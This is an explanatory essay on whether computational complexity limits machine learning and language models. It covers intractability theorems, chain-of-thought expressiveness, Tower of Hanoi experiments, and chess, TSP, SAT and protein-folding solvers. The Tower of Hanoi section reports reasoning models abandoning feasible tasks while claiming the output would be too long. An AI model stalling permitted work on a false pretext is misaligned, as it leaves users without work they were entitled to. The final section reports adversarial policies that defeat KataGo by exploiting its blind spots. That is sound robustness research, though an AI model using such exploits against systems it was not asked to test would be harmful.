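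The reduction is also limited because it sets K equal to k. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, as van Rooij and colleagues state it, no program of up to k bits does better than chance, but a longer one might. If the learning method produced such a program, the procedure would wrongly answer that a perfect program of k bits exists. The reduction therefore doesn't rule out a fast method that needs, say, ten times as much memory as the smallest perfect program. The hardness depends on a size limit, as it does for the three-unit network but not in the results based on ciphers. Engineers generally use networks much larger than the smallest one that would work.

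### From intractability to an amount of compute

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice for very simple situations, where n is small. They say the time and number of examples needed would be astronomical for situations of human complexity. Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not support this second claim without further assumptions.

Even if P and NP differ, NP-hardness implies only that the time needed outgrows every fixed power of n. Both 2ⁿ and n^(log₂ log₂ n) grow this fast. At n = 1,000, the first is about 10³⁰¹ steps, while the second is about nine billion, which a computer running a billion steps per second would finish in nine seconds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would give more definite estimates, but it is now in doubt. The reduction also takes many runs and tests, so any lower bound on the time needed for Perfect-vs-Chance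 would give a smaller one for AI-by-Learning.

We would also need to know n for human situations, and n depends heavily on how a situation is encoded. A photograph of a room takes millions of bits, while a short description of what matters in it may take a few hundred.

The proof gives even less reason to expect that learning needs an astronomical number of examples, because it shows that finding a program that fits the data is hard, not that the data contain too little information. In Perfect-vs-Chance, there are about 2ᵏ programs of up to k bits, and in the second case each example eliminates about half of the programs that still fit. A solver with unlimited time to try every program could therefore distinguish the two cases with slightly more than k examples. For a program of a trillion bits, this is about a trillion yes/no examples, which is far from astronomical.

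Other kinds of proof give explicit numbers. Berner and colleagues could calculate how many examples a learner needs because they specified the network's size, the range of its parameters and the accuracy required. A figure for human-level AI would need similar detail about human behaviour and a lower bound for that exact problem, and nobody has either.

Van Rooij and Guest, two of the original team, have since restated the theorem in stronger terms. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, an article for psychologists published in June 2026, they write that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI, but the theorem does not specify a length of time. They also write that AI systems cannot predict human performance across all domains, though they might match it on well-defined tasks. Van Rooij says in a Radboud University news item about the article, *Psychologists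 shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, that companies "won't even be able to get close" even with astronomical resources. This goes beyond what the original paper claims to prove, because an intractable problem can be solved with enough resources. The article's preprint cites the theorem without mentioning Guerzhoy's reply, which has now appeared in the journal that published the original paper.

The article also applies complexity theory to cognitive science. *How Hard is Cognitive Science?* (Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, 2021) studied the problem of inferring what processes could produce a system's observed behaviour. Van Rooij and Guest cite that analysis alongside the Ingenia theorem as proof that generating theories of the mind is intractable. They conclude that scientists have to propose theories, often badly wrong ones, and improve them slowly. But this means scientists can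 make progress on a problem that is intractable in general, and the same might be true of engineers.

Evolution is another process that succeeded without a guarantee. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) considers someone who believes that P and NP differ and that physical processes cannot feasibly produce human-level language. Since a physical process on Earth did produce it, that person has to believe that something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ. A less drastic answer is that producing human-level language isn't one of the hard cases, and the reduction gives no reason to think it is.

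### A claim about models instead of computing time

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but for a different reason. They say that a computer can only carry out a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human behaviour, however much computation is available. They write that their argument "is not a claim about computational speed or hardware".

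Their reason is that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over many cases can differ from what happens in one case over time. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 per cent per round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies a player's money by 0.9, so almost every player loses about 5 per cent per round in the long run. Machine learning's usual guarantees assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

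Landgrebe and Smith's view conflicts with the Ingenia theorem's setup, in which the engineer can sample perfectly from a fixed distribution of human behaviour. If they are right, no one has access to that distribution, and a result about how long it takes to learn from it is irrelevant.

Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion doesn't follow, however. When the future differs from the training data, a learner is no longer guaranteed to perform well, but it may still do so. They say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, so doing this doesn't require a complete model of the surroundings. They also argue that a program would have to reproduce the workings of the whole human organism to behave intelligently, since even partial disruption, such as intoxication, impairs the brain. But disrupting a working brain shows only what that brain depends on, and other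 systems with the same abilities might work differently.

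## How much computation one answer needs

The results on learning mostly concern the computation needed to find a good program, which for a language model happens during training. Running the trained model takes separate computation, and part of it is easy to calculate. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a transformer with a fixed number of layers. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

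The amount of arithmetic in one pass through a language model depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the question. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, counted the operations in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Every 17-token prompt took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it was about renewable energy or a quadratic equation described in words. The model has about 3.2 billion parameters, so each token took roughly two operations per parameter. Each token the model then writes takes about 6.4 billion more. One pass can't complete a task that needs more steps than the pass contains.

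### What one pass can compute

The number of sequential steps is a tighter limit than the total amount of arithmetic. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, while their depth, the longest chain of gates between input and output, stays fixed. The circuits may include threshold gates, which can count.

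Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a list of swaps, each exchanging two cups. Following the ball takes one simple step per swap, but each step depends on the one before. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length. This limit is mild in practice because a circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, and large models have dozens of layers. For other problems, such as working out everything that follows from a long list of if–then rules, nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

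Trained models can do far less than the theory allows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models that didn't write out their reasoning struggled to chain more than a few steps in one turn.

### What written steps add

In a chain of thought, each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the number of tokens it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for an input of n tokens.

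| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as following the ball |
| About n² | Also whether a network of one-way links connects two points |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps, recording what the machine wrote and where it moved. To read a tape cell, the transformer uses attention to look up the last step that wrote there. Conversely, a polynomial number of passes takes only a polynomial amount of computation, so with that many passes the transformer can't solve any problem outside P.

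The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture, and the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), later work showed that transformers with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers can also use written steps to solve inherently sequential problems. These theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is "likely intractable in practice".

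More tokens don't guarantee better answers either. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how many items models could count, comparing the same model with reasoning on and off in 77 pairs. The median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on, and the median change in counting capacity was zero. Counting is within TC⁰, so the theorems don't imply that it needs written steps, but a model that used its extra tokens well should still have been able to count more items.

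### The claim that agents must fail

Sikka and Sikka draw a much stronger conclusion from the amount of computation in a pass. They estimate that a pass takes about N² × d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. They claim as a theorem that if a prompt contains a task of size n, smaller than N, whose complexity is n³ or higher, a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" in its response. In the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems need more time than any given limit.

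After Wired featured the paper, Landymore reported the claim on the website Futurism in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. He described the level of complexity at which agents supposedly fail as "pretty low" and noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

The theorem doesn't hold even by its own count of operations. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N² × d only if n is larger than d, which is 3,072 for the small Llama model. Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's main examples, never exceeds the limit. Two n-by-n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that lists them has at least 2n² tokens, and one pass performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations. The schoolbook method needs only about n³. The time hierarchy theorem also doesn't identify which everyday tasks are hard, and a task that exceeds the limit forces an error on only some inputs.

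A more basic problem is that N² × d is the amount of computation in one pass, and an answer usually takes many passes. Listing every string of k tokens, another of the paper's examples, takes exponentially many steps, but the model also performs exponentially many passes, because the list is exponentially long and each token in it takes a new pass.

Sikka and Sikka wait until their closing discussion to consider reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They doubt that these models escape the limit, and they give two reasons. The first is that each pass is still bounded. Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows that this doesn't matter, since enough bounded steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation. The second is that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This is true of some tasks, but it makes the limit depend on the budget, which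 developers can raise.

They also argue that one agent can't check another's work. Confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest takes about 10¹⁷ comparisons if the checker compares it with every other route. But dynamic programming solves the problem in about 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds, and an agent able to run programs could use it. For many other problems, such as 3-SAT, checking a proposed answer is quick, even if finding one is slow.

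The paper acknowledges that several models working together can do more than one, and it mentions systems that combine a model with more rigorous methods. Most practical agents are such systems, so the theorem would tell us little about them even if its proof were sound.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Sikka and Sikka cite a study by Apple researchers as evidence that reasoning models fail on complex problems. The study started a public dispute centred on an old puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

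To move n discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player first moves the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 20 need 1,048,575. This minimum has been proved without relying on any conjecture, and it applies to people too. Someone moving one disc per second would need about 12 days without sleep to move 20 discs.

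Choosing each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction. On the remaining turns, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek without reasoning. The models had to list every move without using other software, and a simulator checked the moves. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

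On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones both versions' accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

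In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models were running into limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 discs doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens. Some models had written that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen also noticed that the study had counted unsolvable cases of another puzzle as failures. This was a river-crossing puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three.

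The language model Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's reply, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it contains many mistakes. But the river-crossing objection was sound, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs.

The output limit can't explain the collapse at eight discs, because the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight discs and within the first 100 moves with ten. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers in Spain repeated and extended the experiments. The Decoder reports that they largely confirmed the observations but disputed the interpretation.

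### Why accuracy collapses

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole list right falls with the list's length as follows:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
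| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | less than one in a trillion |

With 99 per cent accuracy per move, the chance of solving the puzzle without an error falls to 8 per cent at eight discs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still fell sharply as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

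Shojaee and colleagues had argued against a related explanation, that the collapse comes from randomness in how models choose tokens. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the likeliest token, it still collapsed at eight discs. But a model can make occasional mistakes without any randomness, so accumulated errors remain a good explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. They explain the river crossing poorly, since Claude went wrong at about the fourth move of an 11-move puzzle. The researchers suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare in training data.

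Some models also stopped early. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on puzzles of up to 12 discs, all of which fitted within the models' limits. It distinguished failures in which the model abandoned the task, claiming that it was too long, from those in which the model tried and made a mistake. Abandoned attempts made up 73 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. Apple's researchers had studied these two models most closely, so many of the failures they saw may have been abandoned attempts. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 11 per cent. Further training of one model on solutions without such claims more than halved the behaviour, which suggests that it was a habit and not a limit on what the model could compute.

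### Writing a program instead

Listing the moves for 20 discs takes about ten million tokens, but a program that prints the list needs only a few lines. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs. In his few trials, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would take about 330,000.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and that allowing software would be like letting a student use a computer in an exam on integration by hand. They have a point, because the Tower of Hanoi program appears in many textbooks, and a model can reproduce it without working anything out. But the question of resources depends only on whether the system can get the answer and how much computation it uses. A model using the small Llama's 6.4 billion operations per token would need about 64 billion operations to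 write out one move, while an ordinary program needs perhaps a few dozen.

A program shifts the routine work from the model to a machine that does it more reliably and with less computation, but the machine still has to print at least the minimum number of moves. Writing a program helps only if the model can find a fast enough method, and nobody knows one for some problems, such as long noisy parities.

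### Listing every move without errors

Models can also carry out very long tasks without writing a program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't produce a long chain of thought before answering. Each call supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

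Voting works well here because the required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each reply is wrong one time in a thousand, and errors are independent, a wrong answer gets three votes ahead about once in a billion steps. A three-vote margin requires at least three calls per step, or more than three million in total.

The method fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested it on a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers swap places on a line. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than the Tower of Hanoi for large n, but a few of the moves are hard for the models. With 13 checkers of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini never finished the 195 moves using voting alone, because more than half of its answers were wrong on some moves. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time when it also predicted several moves ahead and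 the system combined the overlapping predictions.

Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so the difficulty came from the models rather than the puzzle. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found a similarly wide spread among 2025 models on a simple task with many steps. In a single turn, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Complexity theory doesn't predict an 18-fold difference between models doing the same task, and differences in reliability probably explain most of it.

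### A price for each task

Sikka and Sikka suggest that the number of operations in a model's response limits its intelligence. People face the same kind of limit. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so a judgement made in half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row. Nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers that quickly without help or special training, but most adults can do it in a few minutes with a sheet of paper, because they can repeat small steps and write down the results.

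The limit on a single pass is therefore real, but it affects how many tokens or how much running time each task needs and doesn't cap intelligence. These requirements depend on the method as well as the task, so a system that finds a better method can do more with the same resources. Some tasks, such as listing all 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, are infeasible for any system, however intelligent.

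## How machines handle problems that are hard in the worst case

Computers routinely solve problems that are NP-hard or worse. For example, suppose a traveller has 40 items, each with a weight and a value, and wants to pack the most valuable selection that weighs at most 23 kilograms. This problem is NP-hard, and there are about a trillion possible selections. But if the weights are in whole grams, a program can go through the items one at a time and record the most valuable selection so far for every weight up to 23,000 grams. This takes under a million steps. The proof of NP-hardness relies on weights with far more digits than luggage weights have.

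The successes below also give up something that the hardness results require.

| Problem | What the hardness result covers | What programs have achieved | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Perfect play on boards of every size | Superhuman play on the standard board | Perfection and other board sizes |
| Shortest round trip | The exact answer for every set of distances | Provably shortest trips through over 80,000 places | A guaranteed running time |
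| Logical formulas | A correct answer for every formula | Answers for industrial formulas with millions of variables | A guaranteed running time |
| Protein folding | The lowest-energy shape of every chain in a simple model | Accurate shapes for most natural proteins | Arbitrary chains and proof of lowest energy |

### Chess and Go

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in n-by-n chess takes exponential time, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. Demaine, Shen and Wu (2014) point out in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* that two-player games with no limit on their length are generally this hard. Limiting the number of moves makes chess easier, but it probably remains hard. According to *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022), deciding whether White can force checkmate within a polynomial number of moves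 is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

Fraenkel (2006) uses the game of nim to argue against the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Sixty heaps of up to 999 counters each have 10¹⁸⁰ possible positions, more than Go has. But a player who writes the heap sizes in binary can find a winning move, if there is one, in a few hundred simple operations.

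Fraenkel thinks chess is unlikely to have such an easy strategy, partly because of the proof for n-by-n boards. But a game that is hard on n-by-n boards may be manageable on the ordinary board. Draughts is as hard as chess when both are played on n-by-n boards, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team completed a computation showing that perfect play on the ordinary 8-by-8 draughts board leads to a draw.

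Nobody has worked out perfect play for chess or full-size Go, but programs beat people without it. A typical chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move that leads to the best position if both sides play well. The more accurate the estimates are, the less it has to search.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns its estimates by playing against itself. For any position, a neural network outputs a probability for each legal move and an expected result. The search favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, and have not yet been explored much. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured, and its expected result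 closer to the actual result of the game, so the next search starts with better estimates.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. (DeepMind (2018) later gave figures of 60,000 and 60 million.) In 100 games between them, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero stayed ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and fell behind only when given a thirtieth.

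A program can look further ahead if it examines fewer moves in each position. Suppose each position has 30 legal moves. A program that examines all of them, at 70 million positions per second, can look about six moves ahead in a minute, counting each player's moves separately. A program that examines only the three most promising moves can look 14 ahead in the same time, even at 80,000 positions per second. The actual difference was smaller because Stockfish also skips most moves, using rules its programmers wrote.

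AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish but did much more computation on each, so it did no less arithmetic overall. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, estimate that AlphaZero's network uses about 1.8 billion operations per position, which comes to about 140 trillion per second. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads, enough for only a few thousand processor cycles per position. AlphaZero's training also used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games.

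Stockfish later adopted a small neural network too. In tests reported in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), this version examined 4.6 million positions per second, down from 7.5 million, but played better.

Extra search can't always make up for a poor evaluation. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was losing to Stockfish but set up a defence that Stockfish couldn't break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated the game as almost certainly won. Its rating stayed that high for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network, given the same position, put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent in a single evaluation.

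### Chess without search

A program can play chess well without looking beyond its own next move if its evaluation is good enough. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to score 15.3 billion possible moves in positions from ten million human games. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict those scores. To play, the program uses the transformer to score every legal move and chooses the one with the highest score.

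The chess model reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorising positions can't explain its strength.

Search still contributed in other ways. Scoring the training moves took the equivalent of 24 years of Stockfish's time on one processor, although this had to be done only once. The program also sometimes failed to finish off games it was winning, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when at least five moves seemed almost certain to win. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had scored the training moves. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do. Its ratings against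 programs and against people also come from separate groups of players, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) warns against comparing such ratings directly.

A later network by Monroe and Chalmers matched the strength of Ruoss and colleagues' network with a thirtieth of the computation per move, mainly because it had a better way to represent how squares on the board relate to each other. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela Chess Zero, using search and a network of this type, won several top computer chess tournaments in which Stockfish also competed.

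Search remains very useful. In chess's Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means an expected score ten times the opponent's. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates one program at 1,658 when it plays its network's first choice and at 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move. That many searches take an estimated five seconds or less on a consumer graphics card. But the benefit diminishes, and the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

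### The travelling-salesman problem

The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard. In 2025, William Cook and colleagues found a walking route through 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that it was the shortest, although the number of possible routes has more than 367,000 digits. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. This is roughly right for a program that checks every route at a billion per second.

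Their proof starts by calculating a lower limit on the length of any route. Every link between two places gets a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the route uses the link and 0 means that it doesn't. The numbers on the links at each place must add up to two, because a route arrives once and leaves once. Multiplying each link's length by its number and adding the results gives a total length. Linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds the smallest total that these rules allow. Every real route also satisfies the rules, so no route can be shorter than this total.

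At first the total is usually lower than the length of the shortest real route, because the numbers that minimize it may include half-used links or form several separate loops. The program therefore adds rules that every real route obeys but the current numbers break. For example, the numbers on the links between any group of places and the rest must add up to at least two, which rules out separate loops. When new rules stop helping, the program splits the problem into routes that use a certain link and routes that don't. It discards a part once the minimum total for that part is at least the length of the best known route.

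Finding the Korean route took much less time than proving it was the best. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun found the route within about a day of receiving the distances. The proof took until March 2025 and used about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

| Places | Year solved | Parts the search examined | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
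| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The largest of these problems took less than a fifth as long as either of the first two. The team had started choosing each split more carefully, but they say they can't rule out that they were lucky with the Korean map.

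An even larger problem, with 85,900 points, came from chip design at Bell Laboratories. Solving it took over 136 years of processor time, and the work was complete by 2006. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that the tour is optimal, which a separate program can check in about 24 days.

The method is exact, but nobody can guarantee how long it will take on a given map. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a map of Burma with only 33,708 places for which nobody has proved that the best known route is the shortest.

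Accepting a route slightly longer than the shortest makes much larger problems manageable. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 places. The shortest known route, from October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long and at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

Approximation can also be hard. Sanjeev Arora proved in 1996 that, for places on a flat map, a polynomial-time method can find a route within any fixed percentage of the shortest length. But when the distances come from an arbitrary table, which need not fit any map, even guaranteeing a route at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest is NP-hard.

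### Logic solvers

Programs that solve logical formulas have also done far better than their worst case suggests. Suppose an engineer changes a chip's design and wants to know whether any input makes the old and new versions give different outputs. This question translates into a switch puzzle like the earlier ones, sometimes with millions of switches. Modern programs can often solve it in minutes or hours.

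A solver guesses the setting of one switch and works out what the rules then force. For example, if switch 4 is off and a rule requires switch 4 or switch 9 to be on, then switch 9 must be on. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies which of them caused it and adds a rule against that combination. A rule against one combination of settings for three switches eliminates an eighth of the possible ways to set all the switches. This works well on chip designs because each part connects to only a few others, so a contradiction often involves few switches.

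This method fails on some simple puzzles. One is to put 51 letters into 50 pigeonholes with no two letters in the same hole. People can see that this is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for the kind of reasoning these solvers use, the number of steps needed to show it grows exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that can count needs very few steps, just as Gaussian elimination makes parity problems easy.

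### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. A common simplified model represents the chain as beads on a grid, some of which repel water. The lowest-energy fold is the one that puts the most water-repelling beads next to each other. In 1998, two groups of researchers proved that finding this fold is NP-hard, one for flat grids and the other for three-dimensional ones.

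In a 2020 blind test, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins before the measured shapes were released. Its typical error in the position of the main chain was about a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

AlphaFold predicts how a protein folds without searching for the fold with the lowest energy. DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured. AlphaFold also compares a protein's amino acid sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one requires a matching change at the other.

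Proofs that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard rely on chains constructed to encode other NP-hard problems. Evolved proteins are not worst-case inputs like these. Many fold within seconds, and researchers have no reason to think that molecules can solve hard search problems quickly. A chain whose lowest-energy shape was very hard to find would probably get stuck in another shape, and natural selection would tend to remove it.

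AlphaFold therefore may not work for an arbitrary amino-acid chain, and it provides no proof that the shape it predicts has the lowest energy. Its predictions are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, because it has less evolutionary data to work from.

### Random puzzles and ciphers

Chess positions from real games, road maps, chip designs and natural proteins have far more regularities than random logic puzzles do, and a program can exploit these regularities if its inductive bias suits them.

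In a puzzle with n switches and r × n rules, each involving three switches chosen at random, a random setting of the switches obeys any one rule with probability 7/8. The average number of solutions is therefore 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn). If r is above about 5.19, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so nearly all large puzzles have no solution. The average overstates how often solutions exist, because a few puzzles have a huge number of them. Experiments suggest that nearly all large puzzles already have no solution once r is above about 4.27.

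Puzzles far below this ratio are usually easy to solve. Near it, solvers that must prove a puzzle has no solution can handle only a few hundred switches, compared with the millions in some chip designs. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that the reasoning such solvers use takes exponentially many steps on nearly all random puzzles with a fixed ratio well above the critical one. This average-case lower bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it applies to only one kind of reasoning.

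Finding a solution can be easier than proving that none exists. In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method, drawn from the physics of disordered materials, that can solve puzzles with a million switches and about 4.2 rules per switch. So even random puzzles have statistical regularities that the right method can use.

Cryptographers try to eliminate useful regularities. AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, has at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try 2¹²⁸ keys. After 25 years of public study, the best known attack on the full cipher with 128-bit keys is only about four times faster than trying every key.

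People trust AES because these attacks have failed. For some other problems in cryptography, mathematicians can prove that typical inputs are about as hard as the worst ones. One example is finding x from the remainder when gˣ is divided by p, where p is a large prime, g is suitably chosen, and both are public.

Suppose a program could quickly find x from gˣ for 1 per cent of inputs. To solve any input, we could multiply it by gʳ for a random r, which turns it into a random input whose answer is x + r. If the program solves that one, subtracting r gives x, and we can easily check the result. If it fails, we try another r, and on average about 100 attempts are enough. So a fast method for 1 per cent of inputs would give a fast method for all of them. A learner therefore can't succeed here by specialising in typical cases, the way AlphaFold does with proteins.

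Nobody has proved that this problem is hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it quickly. Attackers usually avoid the problem by stealing the key or exploiting a mistake in the software that uses the cipher.

### Adversarial opponents in Go

Breaking a good cipher is hard for every known method, but an opponent can also choose situations that are hard for one particular program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program based on AlphaZero's methods. Their program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

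The adversary won mainly by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, not by playing good Go. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Expert human players could learn this method and beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it still won many games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports another successful attack on a later version, which had received more than twice as much of this defensive training.

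| Version of KataGo | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Superhuman settings | Over 97% |
| May 2023, with defensive training | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| May 2023, with defensive training | 100,000 visits | 17.5% |
| December 2023, with more defensive training | 512 visits | 91%, using a new trick |

The new trick led KataGo to give away two stones again and again, without involving a ring, and it became less effective when KataGo searched more. Newly trained adversaries also beat a version that had gone through repeated rounds of defensive training and one with a different network design.

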